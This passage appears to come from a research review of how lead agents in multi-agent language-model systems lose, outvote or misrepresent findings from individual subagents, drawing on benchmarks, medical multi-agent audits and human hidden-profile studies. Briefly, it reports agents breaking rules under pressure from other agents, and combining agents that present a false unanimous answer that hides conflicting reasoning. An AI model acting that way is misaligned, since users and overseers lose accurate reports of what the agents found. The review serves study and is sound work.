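Failure to connect correct results is the error type closest to a dropped finding, though it also includes cases where the lead agent received every result but nobody combined them. Gottesman and colleagues counted how many of ten training questions showed each type of error. Poor use of subagents, misuse of tools and wordy answers were the most common at first. The rewriting reduced the failures to connect results, but the problems with subagents and tools remained. The coding agent never changed the format subagents use to report to the lead agent.

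The improved system answered 71.9% of 890 test questions fully correctly, up from 67.3%, but it also took 250 subagent steps per question instead of 152. The error counts come from ten questions that the researchers chose because every system they started with had failed them, so the counts can't show how common each failure is in normal use.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on eight kinds of task. The lead agent could not use tools or solve the task itself, and it saw only part of the task material, so it depended heavily on its subagents. A judge model graded how well it divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. The models consistently got their lowest grades for combining the results. The drop was largest on the two tasks chosen to test this skill, writing long survey articles from several papers and filling in tables from web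 searches.

On the table task, the best lead agent, GPT-5.4, scored 38.67 out of 100 and the weakest scored 11.32. These scores also depend on whether the subagents found the right information, so they don't measure what the lead agent lost. The judge's grades are more relevant, but they depend on coherence as well as completeness. A lead agent could get a low grade for joining its subagents' drafts clumsily even if it kept every finding.

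## Why does a point made by only one subagent get left out?

A lead agent can leave out a point made by only one subagent without deciding against it or seeing any objection to it. Suppose it condenses several reports and treats every mention of a point alike, giving each an independent 70% chance of getting into the answer. A point in one report then reaches the user 70% of the time. A point in three reports is left out only if all three mentions are dropped, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, so it reaches the user 97.3% of the time.

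### How repetition protects a point

When designers divide the work well, most findings come from only one subagent, so most of the findings that get lost do too. Suppose three subagents report the same five points, and each adds five that no other subagent reports. If each mention of a point independently has a 70% chance of getting that point into the answer, the answer will contain on average 4.9 of the five shared points and 10.5 of the 15 that only one subagent reported. About 97% of the missing points will then be ones that only one subagent reported, and someone comparing the answer with the reports could easily mistake this for a bias against such points.

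A second round of condensing, as in *HTN-Orchestrate*, makes the loss worse. If a mention has a 70% chance of surviving each layer, a point found by only one subagent survives both layers 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. A point found by three subagents is more likely to survive, but its chance depends on where the three mentions are combined. If they go through separate branches, at least one survives both layers 86.7% of the time. If one agent combines them into a single sentence at the first layer, the point has only one mention left at the second, and its chance falls to 0.973 × 0.7 = 68.1%.

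The 70% is only an illustration. The models in Huang and colleagues' test kept 53% of retrieved facts in full. At that rate, a point in one report would reach the final answer 53% of the time and a point in three reports about 90% of the time, so the gap would be wider.

In practice, the mentions won't be kept or dropped independently. A lead agent that considers warranty terms off topic will leave them out no matter how many reports contain them. In the extreme case, where all three mentions are always kept or dropped together, the common point also gets into the answer only 70% of the time, and repetition gives it no advantage. Assuming independence can also understate the advantage of repetition. If the lead agent takes repetition as a sign of importance, a common point gets into the answer more than 97.3% of the time and a lone one less than 70%. A length limit has a similar effect, because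 every common point in the answer leaves less room for a lone one.

Using one inclusion rate for every point also hides the lead agent's judgement. An average of 70% could come from keeping 95% of recall notices and 20% of telephone numbers, in which case most of the omissions would be good editing.

Researchers can check one prediction of this arithmetic. If mentions survive independently, a point made in only one report should be equally likely to survive whether the agent condensing that report reads it alone or with three others.

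### What happens where reports meet

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that bear on this prediction. It contains 900 tasks in which two to six agents with fixed roles work together on software engineering, data engineering or DevOps (deploying and running software). The tasks are split evenly among five network shapes, such as a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, and a fully connected network, where every agent can reach every other. The benchmark tests for four failures: breaking a rule under pressure from other agents, spreading a false claim, leaking private information into a later task, and losing information along the way. The 232 tasks that test for lost information are the most relevant here.

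In these tasks, the researchers planted a marked string, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, with an agent at the start of the network. The string stood for something the later agents needed. The researchers searched each agent's output for it, then divided the deepest layer where it appeared by the deepest layer in the network, with layers numbered from 0. In a chain of four agents, the last agent is at layer 3, so if the string appears only in the first two agents' outputs, the score is 1/3. An average of 50% can therefore mean that the string got all the way through in half of the tasks, that it got halfway in all of them, or something in between.

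The table shows the average scores for the three shapes in which agents have to forward information. It also shows how often a handoff lost the string when the sending agent's output contained it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Score, chain | Score, branching tree | Score, merging branches | Lost per handoff, chain | Lost per handoff, merging branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 3 | 16 |
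| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 8 | 27 |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 16 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.3 | 49.3 | 20.7 | 40 | 65 |

All four models did worst where branches merge, meaning one agent combines the output of two or more others, as a lead agent does. GPT 4.1 mini scored 96.2% and 100% in the remaining two shapes, where agents can mostly reach each other directly. Mazumder and colleagues attribute these scores to the absence of forwarding rather than to better reasoning. Even Llama scored 100% in fully connected networks.

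Agents in merging networks lost the string 1.6 to 5.0 times as often per handoff as agents in chains. If the other reports didn't affect whether a mention survived, the rates should be about equal, because in both cases the mention has to survive one agent's rewriting. The higher rate suggests that an agent is more likely to drop a point found in only one report when it has other reports to merge. The average number of inputs per agent was almost unrelated to the score (a correlation of −0.07), which doesn't fit this explanation well, but with six agents at most, that number can't vary much.

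The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers wrote each task for one network shape, so the merging tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to merging. They balanced the shapes by subject and complexity, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For GPT 4.1 mini, the difference between chains and merging networks just misses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.058), although the differences across all five shapes are clear for every model.

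### Where the marked string disappeared

The researchers traced the 90 runs in which the string failed to get all the way through a merging network. In 47 of them, about half, the merging agent received a report containing the string but left it out of its own output. In 22, about a quarter, the string never reached the merging agent, almost always because the agent that started with it never mentioned it. In the other 21, the merging agent passed the string on and a later agent dropped it.

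In one run with GPT 4.1 mini, an agent had to turn two reports into a configuration file for deploying software. One report labelled the string a "Critical Security Constraint" and required all software images to come from an approved private registry. The agent wrote a complete file, with the number of copies to run, the update strategy and the resource limits, but left out the string and the registry rule. The omission is hard to blame on the report, which had marked the point as critical.

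The same filtering may also keep out errors. In other tasks, Mazumder and colleagues planted a false statement with one agent and measured the share of later responses that treated it as true. For GPT 4.1 mini, the share was 18.5% in chains and 7.1% in merging networks, and merging networks had the lowest share for all four models. The evidence is weak because the differences between network shapes were statistically significant only for Llama. But if merging agents drop lone claims whether they are true or false, making the agents keep more of these claims would also let more errors through.

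Exact matching may exaggerate the loss. If an agent wrote "use only images from the approved registry" without the string, the test would count the rule as lost even though the output included it. The researchers checked the 47 synthesis failures for paraphrases and found no words in common between the strings and the outputs. But the check probably couldn't detect paraphrases, because it seems to have treated each string as a single word. One string was DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, and the output in that run was a plan for a data pipeline, which almost certainly contained the word "data", yet the check found no match. The researchers also compared the content in that run, and the plan did lack the 97-day limit on keeping raw data. They published this kind of comparison for only two of the 47 cases.

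The models are a larger limitation, because all four are small or cheap and three date from 2024 or 2025. Qwen, the strongest, lost the string in 16% of handoffs in merging networks, compared with 65% for Llama, so a current lead agent would probably lose less. It might still do worse at merging than at forwarding. Qwen's loss rate in merging networks was 5.0 times its rate in chains, the highest ratio of the four models, though mainly because it lost so little in chains.

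### Minority views in summaries of public opinion

A single model summarising many short texts also represents rare content slightly less well than common content. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studies how well language models summarise public consultations. For two of its questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question from people in the United States. They had models summarise each set and scored how well the summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

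They defined minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their view differed from most people's in the country and counted everyone who said yes. Second, they used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The software grouped the opinions by stance or topic and flagged those that were unusually far from their neighbours. For tariffs, it flagged the most unusual tenth of each group, 108 opinions in all. One was that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race.

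When minority opinions were identified from participants' own answers, they scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. When the software identified them, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. To check whether group size alone caused these gaps, the researchers drew random groups of the same size as the minority groups. The random groups differed from the remaining opinions by only 0.001 to 0.002.

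The gaps are small but consistent, and they appeared under two definitions that picked out mostly different people. Fewer than one in ten opinions in the combined minority groups met both definitions. Many of the people who thought they were in a minority had written fairly common opinions in an uncertain tone, for example that judging the tariffs required more data. The researchers suggest that summaries miss these opinions because people expressed them less clearly or confidently. If so, when only one subagent reports a recall notice and adds "this may concern a different model", the finding is at a disadvantage both because it is rare and because it is hedged.

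The scores come from a model that the researchers trained on human ratings, and it agrees only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48). That is enough to compare large groups of opinions but not to judge whether a summary represents any single opinion.

A summary of opinions also has a different purpose from a research answer. If 20 of 1,000 people hold a view, a fair summary gives it little space, and it can reasonably leave out one participant's use of AI to help brew kombucha. In a research answer, a recall notice is just as important when only one of four subagents finds it. The study therefore supports the claim that condensing favours common content, but the gaps it found can't show how many important findings a lead agent would lose.

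### Hidden profiles in human groups

Psychologists found a similar pattern in groups of people. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good qualities and four bad. B and C had four of each. The rest of each 16-item profile was neutral.

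In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In others, the researchers distributed the information so that A looked weak to each member. Everyone read all four of A's bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each member. In one version, everyone also read all of B's good qualities but only one of the bad ones. Together, the four students still had the complete profiles. Psychologists now call this a hidden profile, because the group can identify the best choice only by combining what each member alone knows.

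Although the researchers had warned all participants that other members might have different information, only 18% of the groups with divided information chose A, compared with 83% of the groups in which everyone had read everything. Discussion did little to correct the first impression. In the version that favoured B, 61% of the students preferred B before the discussion and 75% preferred B after it. Students then remembered more of the winning candidate's good qualities, most of which they had all read beforehand.

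Stasser and Titus explained this with a model in which people recall and mention only some of what they know, so an item is more likely to come up if more members know it. The arithmetic is the same as with the three reports. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning an item they know, an item known to all four comes up 76% of the time and an item known to one comes up 30% of the time. In the model, people also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, so the group can miss A's good qualities even if nobody argues against them.

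Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise its findings: groups discussed substantially more common information than unique information, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three worked out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on common information, which everyone already had, but only the amount of unique information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

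### Hidden profiles with language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns the experiment into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In each of its 65 tasks, the facts that every agent receives favour a wrong answer, and each agent also has information that no other agent has.

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking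 the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

None of the four private facts looks decisive to the agent that has it, just as the subagent in the pressure-cooker example thought the months of manufacture were a minor detail.

Across 15 models, agents chose the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussing the tasks in groups, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts at the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result, at 67.1%. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

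Further tests showed that the agents mostly failed to share the facts but could usually draw the right conclusion once they had them. Li and colleagues reran 18 of the tasks and required each agent to put all its information into its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The researchers also tried adding a "secretary", an agent that, after each round, summarised everything the others had disclosed. The secretary couldn't include facts that nobody had mentioned, and accuracy reached only 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini.

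Requiring agents to share facts worked better than asking them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 46.7% when their instructions told them to share all their information, while single agents with all the facts scored 73.3%. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 80.0% when a short procedure required each agent to contribute one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option. A similar requirement could help in subagents' reports, since a subagent that has to name the fact most likely to change the answer is less likely to leave out a recall notice.

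Adding agents did not solve the problem either. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, and the larger groups were tested on only five tasks per size, which differed from the smaller groups' tasks. The result is a reason to be cautious about large teams, but it does not measure how much each extra agent reduces the gain from discussion.

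Newer models have the same weakness when nobody directs the discussion. Babu and colleagues gave the HiddenBench tasks to DeepSeek-v4-Pro and found that groups speaking in a fixed order were right 43.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% for agents that had all the facts. They then added a controller, a program that follows the discussion and chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask it. DeepSeek's accuracy rose to between 86.7% and 100%, depending on the version of the controller. When the researchers removed one of the controller's options at a time, accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer ask an agent that had said little for its most useful facts.

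### Why a discussion is only a partial analogy

Agents in a discussion choose what to say while listening to the others, and they can settle on an answer before the important facts come up. Subagents that don't see one another's reports can't persuade each other to agree early, and each is explicitly told to report what it found. In that respect, a lead-agent system is closer to the HiddenBench runs that required agents to share their information, where accuracy was above 90%.

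Those runs were much easier than a real synthesis, though. In the evacuation task, each agent had eight facts, seven of which the others also had, and could list them all in a short message. A subagent that has read 100 pages has to choose what to report. The ordinary HiddenBench discussions may be a better guide to how well models choose, because the instructions limited each message to one or two sentences. That limit is probably one reason agents left out private facts.

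The members of each group also had many facts in common that pointed to the wrong answer. Subagents with separate assignments may have little in common beyond the user's question and what the model learned in training. The bias towards common information could therefore be weaker among subagents than among people who have read mostly the same profile. It would be stronger if several subagents searched the same well-known websites and only one looked elsewhere.

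HiddenBench also counts how many agents vote for the right option, whereas a research answer can reach the right conclusion and still omit a fact the user needs. The 30.1% is not an estimate for ordinary work either, because the researchers chose tasks in which private facts decide the outcome. GPT-4.1 generated 200 tasks, and the researchers kept only the 57 that agents usually solved when they had all the facts and usually failed when each had only its own share.

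## What happens when one subagent contradicts the others?

When one subagent contradicts the others, the lead agent has to decide how to handle the disagreement. For example, it can't claim both that a manufacturer recalled a pressure cooker and that it never did. It can count the reports on each side, judge which report has the better evidence, or write a text that tries to reconcile them, but any of these methods can lose a minority finding that is correct.

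Some conflicts come only from the wording. In the pressure-cooker example, three subagents found no recall and one found a recall notice. All four reports can be accurate. But if the three write "the maker has not recalled this model" when they mean "I found no recall on the pages I searched", the lead agent sees three reports that contradict the fourth.

Most of the evidence comes from a simpler setting, in which several agents use the same material to answer the same question by choosing an option or calculating a number. Researchers can then check the answers against a key. Subagents with separate assignments read different material, so the number of reports on each side is weaker evidence of which side is right.

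### Counting, judging and merging

A lead agent that goes by majority vote discards every minority finding, whether right or wrong, and ignores the reasons in the reports. In the example, the subagent that reported the recall is outvoted three to one, although it was the only one that searched the regulator's records.

A model acting as judge can read the subagents' reasons and side with the one that disagrees. It can also favour the popular claim, or reject a correct majority answer for a wrong minority one. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the outvoted agent was right in about a quarter of two-to-one splits, yet a judge model did worse overall than majority voting.

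Merging gives the lead agent the most freedom. *ORCH* (2026) describes a system in which three agents write free-text analyses and a merger agent uses them to answer a multiple-choice question. The merger can choose an option that none of the three picked, for example after combining their reasons for ruling out the others. Similarly, a lead agent could work out that a notice on the regulator's site can be correct even if other sources don't mention a recall, and report the recall. But it could also weaken the notice to a vague remark about a possible issue.

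Lead agents in research systems normally merge reports, but they can still count or judge along the way.

### Outvoted specialists in medical systems

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a wrong majority prevails over a correct minority. The study tested six systems in which language models act as a team of medical experts and answer multiple-choice questions, half of them about medical images. In five, a model combines the agents' opinions, much as a lead agent does.

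One failure that researchers have looked for is "suppression of correct minority views by incorrect consensus". A case counts only when an agent gives the correct answer as a minority view and a later synthesis or decision step keeps the majority's wrong answer. If all the agents make the same mistake, the case doesn't count, because no agent had a correct view to suppress.

In one case, the agents had to decide whether the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged on a scan. The radiology agent correctly said they were, but the cardiology and internal medicine agents said they were normal. The combining agent read all three arguments, noted the disagreement, and acknowledged that expertise in imaging was relevant. It still chose "normal" because two of the three agents supported it.

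To find this failure, Zhu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the discussion at each synthesis or decision step. It flagged the failure in 4.67% of 15,601 checks, ranging from 2.60% to 6.41% across the six question sets. Some cases have several such steps, so the share of cases with at least one flag was slightly higher, at 5.11% overall and 2.88% to 7.42% by question set.

The researchers left the sixth system, ReConcile, out of this measure. It chooses the answer by a vote weighted by the agents' confidence, so no model writes a synthesis that an auditor could check for how it treated the minority's reasons. ReConcile can still discard a correct minority answer, but the 5.11% figure doesn't cover those cases.

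The total behind the 5.11% includes cases in which all the agents agreed, so the figure isn't the share of correct minorities that lost. The paper doesn't report how often a correct minority appeared, but if one appeared in a tenth of cases, about half of those minorities lost. The rate was lowest on MedQA and SLAKE, the two question sets where single models generally scored highest, probably in part because the agents had less to disagree about.

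The suppression rate rose from about 3.8% in the first round of discussion to between 17% and 19% in the second and third. These systems generally start another round only if the agents have not agreed, so later rounds contain more contested cases. The increase therefore doesn't show that discussion makes suppression worse, but the higher figures may be a better guide to what happens once agents disagree.

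Doctors reviewed 20 checks that the auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, had flagged for this failure and 20 that it had not. They confirmed 14 of the flags and agreed with the auditor on all 20 unflagged checks. The true rate could therefore be lower than reported, although 20 unflagged checks are too few to rule out missed cases. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models under test, and the teams built on it had the lowest rates. It may have combined opinions better than the other models, or it may have missed more failures when auditing those teams.

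Deferring to the specialist is not a safe rule, even though it would have worked in the ventricles case. Zhu and colleagues found that in 28.76% of cases, the combining agent accepted a view because of the speaker's role, or because the response was long and full of jargon, without checking it against the case. They call this authority bias. A lead agent could make a similar mistake by trusting whichever subagent it had labelled the expert.

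Merging can also hide a conflict in the agents' reasoning when they agree on the answer. When asked which lymph nodes count as distant in oesophageal cancer, three agents chose the same wrong option but relied on incompatible staging rules. The combining agent treated the conflict as a difference in terminology and gave a unanimous answer, losing a disagreement that could have exposed the error. Zhu and colleagues found this kind of failure in 5.48% of cases.

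### Comparing arguments where they diverge

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to resolve disagreements without counting votes. Its system, AgentAuditor, takes several agents' solutions to a problem, usually three, and splits each one into short steps. It then merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, forming a tree in which agents share a path while they reason alike and the path forks where they diverge.

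At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps leading up to the fork and the next few steps on each branch. It looks for errors in arithmetic or logic, ignored constraints and unsupported assumptions, then follows the better branch to the next fork. Agents that repeat the same argument share a branch, so the auditor compares arguments regardless of how many agents made each one.

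The auditor can still see how many agents support a branch, which could bias it. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches, including pairs where the right branch had less support.

In one problem, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so the correct total is 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. One agent added the cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the pizzas are cut differently. Another counted the host as a seventh eater. Majority voting gave a wrong answer. AgentAuditor rejected each faulty branch at the step where the mistake occurred and chose the remaining agent's answer.

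The table separates questions that the majority got right from those that only a minority got right. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and AMC contains competition problems. The figures show the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Method | Majority right, GSM8K | Majority right, AMC | Only minority right, GSM8K | Only minority right, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
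| Model as judge | 89.60 | 83.33 | 6.70 | 72.73 |
| Model solves the problem again | 76.87 | 75.00 | 34.65 | 3.64 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28 | 91.67 | 65.35 | 81.82 |

Majority voting, by definition, keeps every correct majority answer and recovers no correct minority answers. On GSM8K, the judge lost about a tenth of the correct majority answers and recovered only 6.70% of the correct minority answers. AgentAuditor lost fewer than 3% of the correct majority answers and recovered 65.35% of the correct minority answers.

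The 6.70% is low for a model acting as a judge. On AMC, the judge recovered 72.73% of the correct answers that an agent had given but voting had missed. On two sets of factual questions, MuSiQue and TriviaQA, it recovered 51.2% and 53.0%. The trained AgentAuditor recovered 64.8% on MuSiQue and 47.7% on TriviaQA. Although the judge recovered more on TriviaQA, it scored 58.53% there, below majority voting's 59.87%, because it also overturned correct majorities. AgentAuditor scored 63.37% on the same questions.

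The table may also rest on few questions. Yang and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but the AMC figures for correct majorities are all exact twelfths, so that group may contain only 12 questions. The GSM8K groups can't cover the whole test either, because if the judge had lost a tenth of all correct majorities, its overall score would have been far below that of voting, and the two were close. The models had only three to eight billion parameters, so a current lead agent would probably judge better.

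In most of voting's errors on the factual questions (83.1% on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA), none of the three agents had the right answer. Voting had not overruled a correct minority in these cases, and no other method of choosing among the agents' answers could have helped.

A lead agent would find it hard to copy this approach with the reports it usually receives, because AgentAuditor works from the agents' reasoning and a subagent's report may contain only a conclusion. If one subagent reports "recall found" and another reports "no recall found", the lead agent can see that they disagree but not why. If the reports also include where each subagent looked and how it matched the model number, the lead agent can narrow the dispute to whether the extra letter in the notice means a different product. It can then send a subagent to check that.

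### How a majority can become a minority

The lead agent may not see how many subagents took each side if other agents have already combined some of the reports. For example, nine subagents might work in three branches, each with a branch lead that combines their reports before passing them to the lead agent.

| Branch | Subagents' answers | Winner | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
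| 1 | A, A, B | A | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | A, A, B | A | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B, B, B | B | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | A, by two branches to one | 4 | 5 |

Five of the nine subagents answered B. But if each branch lead passes up only its branch's majority answer, the lead agent at the top receives A, A and B, and answers A. Each branch lead reported its majority correctly, but two of them left out a B that was outvoted in their branch, so the lead agent can't tell that those two Bs existed. If the branch leads pass up the counts instead, the lead agent can add them and answer B.

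Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how often discarding minority votes can change the final answer. Nine workers in three groups of three, choosing between two answers, can vote in 2⁹ = 512 ways. If each group passes up only its winning answer, the result differs from a single vote among all nine in 54 of those ways, or about 11%. Passing up the vote counts instead always gives the same result as the single vote.

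A minority needs at least four of the nine votes to reverse the result, because it must win two branches with at least two votes in each. All 54 reversals are therefore five-to-four splits, and they make up about a fifth of the 252 such splits. A proportionally smaller minority can win when there are more layers. With 27 subagents and three layers of voting, eight votes are enough if they are distributed the right way. A system such as *HTN-Orchestrate*, which condenses reports at several levels of a task tree, could have this problem if its intermediate summaries gave only conclusions.

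Krishnamaneni and Kurni produced these votes by enumerating every possible combination, without running any language models. In practice, some combinations would be more likely than others. If each worker independently makes an error 20% of the time, passing up only the winners raises the error rate of the final answer from 1.96% to 3.02%.

Reporting how many subagents support each finding protects the majority's finding, but a correct minority is still outvoted. For the minority's finding to have a chance, the branch lead also has to pass the evidence for it to the lead agent. For example, the branch lead could write, "Two subagents found no recall. One found a regulator's notice covering units made in March and April 2024."

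### When several reports share one mistake

Even an accurate count of the subagents on each side can mislead. Majority voting works well when voters are usually right and make their mistakes independently, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. For example, if nine subagents are each wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 1.96% of the time.

Subagents' reports are not independent if they rely on the same source. Suppose a retailer wrongly states that the recall covers only cookers made in 2023, and a news site and an owners' forum repeat the statement. Three subagents could each read a different one of these pages and report the same wrong date, so the lead agent would have three reports based on one source. Subagents also often run on the same model, so they may misread different pages in the same way.

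Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows how quickly this weakens a majority. If N agents each have a probability p of being right, and the average correlation between their results is ρ, the variance of the share that is right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With no correlation, the last factor is 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With positive correlation, the variance is the same as for a smaller group of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones, and adding more agents with the same correlation never raises that number to 2.

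In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, a shared failure such as a bad source raises each worker's error rate from 20% to 80% in 10% of cases. With these failures included, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of all cases, up from 1.96%. Passing only the winning answers upward does far less damage in this model, adding about one percentage point of error.

Unanimous answers are especially suspect when a shared failure is stronger. When the workers' error rate during a failure was 90%, unanimous answers were wrong 24.28% of the time, compared with 11.75% for all answers. In ordinary cases, nine workers who are each right 80% of the time are all right only about 13% of the time. During a shared failure, all nine are wrong about 39% of the time. Complete agreement is therefore a warning sign in this model, although the percentages depend on the assumed failure rates and don't describe real agents.

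This affects which answers a lead agent should check. Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared several ways of choosing about a quarter of the cases for review by a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. With the milder failure, checking the closest votes cut the final error rate to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking at random. With the stronger failure, checking the closest votes left it at 9.98%, compared with 9.41% for checking at random. Checking unanimous answers first worked best, cutting the rate to 6.73%. A lead agent that investigates only open disagreements could miss the mistakes that all its subagents share.

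Checking doesn't help if the verifier shares the mistake. When the verifier was always wrong during the milder shared failure, checking every case gave an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% with no checks. Similarly, the lead agent gets no new evidence by sending another subagent to the same misleading page.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend recording where evidence came from and which sources the branches share. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because different pages can repeat the same statement. If three subagents deny the recall and all rely on the manufacturer's website, the lead agent should treat their reports as one piece of evidence. Similarly, if a second subagent supports the recall with a news article quoting the regulator's notice, it has confirmed that the notice exists but has not independently confirmed what the notice says about the fault.

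## Does the lead agent favour what it already believes?

A lead agent has beliefs from its training before it reads any reports. In the pressure-cooker example, it might assume that a well-known maker would have announced any recall on its own website. That belief can keep the user from seeing the recall notice if the lead agent writes the belief into a subagent's task, distrusts the report that contradicts it, or stops the search once the first reports agree with it.

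Lead agents sometimes overrule correct reports, but in the most direct experiment so far they rarely did so openly. Wrong assumptions in the tasks they wrote were much more common.

### What delegation did to accuracy

Stojanovska and colleagues compared questions that a lead agent might answer from memory with questions about facts too recent for it to know. They used four kinds of fact: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, countries' GDP growth, and the launch years of award-winning products. The older facts dated from 2014 to 2019, or from 2021 for products. The recent ones, from 2025 and 2026, became available only after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

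The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each answered from memory alone, as a single agent with web search, and as a lead agent with either forced or optional delegation. The lead agent had to pass every item to a subagent under forced delegation, but could answer an item itself under optional delegation if it thought it knew the answer. It could not search the web in either version, and its subagents ran on the same model.

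The table gives the average share of items answered correctly.

| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation did as well as a single agent on older facts but fell 9 percentage points behind on recent ones, where optional delegation fell 11 points behind. This fits the idea that a lead agent's own knowledge helps when it is right and does harm when it is missing or wrong. But the pattern did not hold for every model. Qwen did better under forced delegation than alone in six of eight comparisons, and Claude did slightly better with delegation on recent GDP figures (0.73 against 0.68).

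The largest fall was GPT-5's on recent GDP questions, from 0.89 alone to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. Wrong beliefs probably explain little of this, because a question that names a country and a year is hard to misread, and GPT-5's subagents often failed to open the web pages they needed. Its fall on recent books, from 0.91 alone to 0.52 with optional delegation and 0.60 with forced delegation, is more relevant, although that test had only 100 books. All four models are also more than a year old.

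### When a belief gets into the task

A wrong assumption in the lead agent's prompt can change what a subagent looks for. GPT-5, the lead agent that took the novel *The Calamity Club* for a film, made a similar mistake in another run. The user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked a subagent about Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent replied 2015, which is correct for the song. Reading the report more carefully would not have helped, because the subagent had answered the question GPT-5 asked.

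To see how often this happens, Stojanovska and colleagues compared the lead agents' prompts with the original questions about books. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 specified the type of work, such as "novel", in up to 98% of its prompts about older books, and 93% of those additions were correct. For recent books, only 6% were correct. When GPT-5 worked alone and added the type of work to its first search for a recent book, it was right 63% of the time. Claude's additions under forced delegation were correct 64% of the time for older books and never for recent ones. When lead agents added an author's name for a recent book, the name was always wrong, though GPT-5 added names much less often for recent books than for older ones.

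These percentages are shares of the additions, not of all prompts. The task also encouraged guessing. In the quoted example, the question lists titles without saying that they are books, and the lead agent's instructions required each subtask to be self-contained. A lead agent that doesn't recognise a title then has to pass on an ambiguous question or guess what the title refers to. A single agent may make the same wrong guess, but it sees the search results that contradict it.

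Banning assumptions altogether would not help either. In one run, the lead agent correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book.

### What a wrong hypothesis does to a search

A subagent with web access could in principle discover that its instructions are wrong. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether single agents do this. They built 200 small collections of invented documents, each with a question such as who wrote a certain set of tables. In each collection, three documents supported the right answer and three supported a wrong one. The models could not know the answers from training because the material was fictional.

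In one version, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user also named the wrong author, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The agent could make eight tool calls, each to run a search or open a document. Xiao and Yu recorded whether any document supporting the right author appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened one, and whether it answered correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user suggested the wrong author. Negative numbers are increases.

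| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence found | Counter-evidence opened | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Did not find it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Did not find it |
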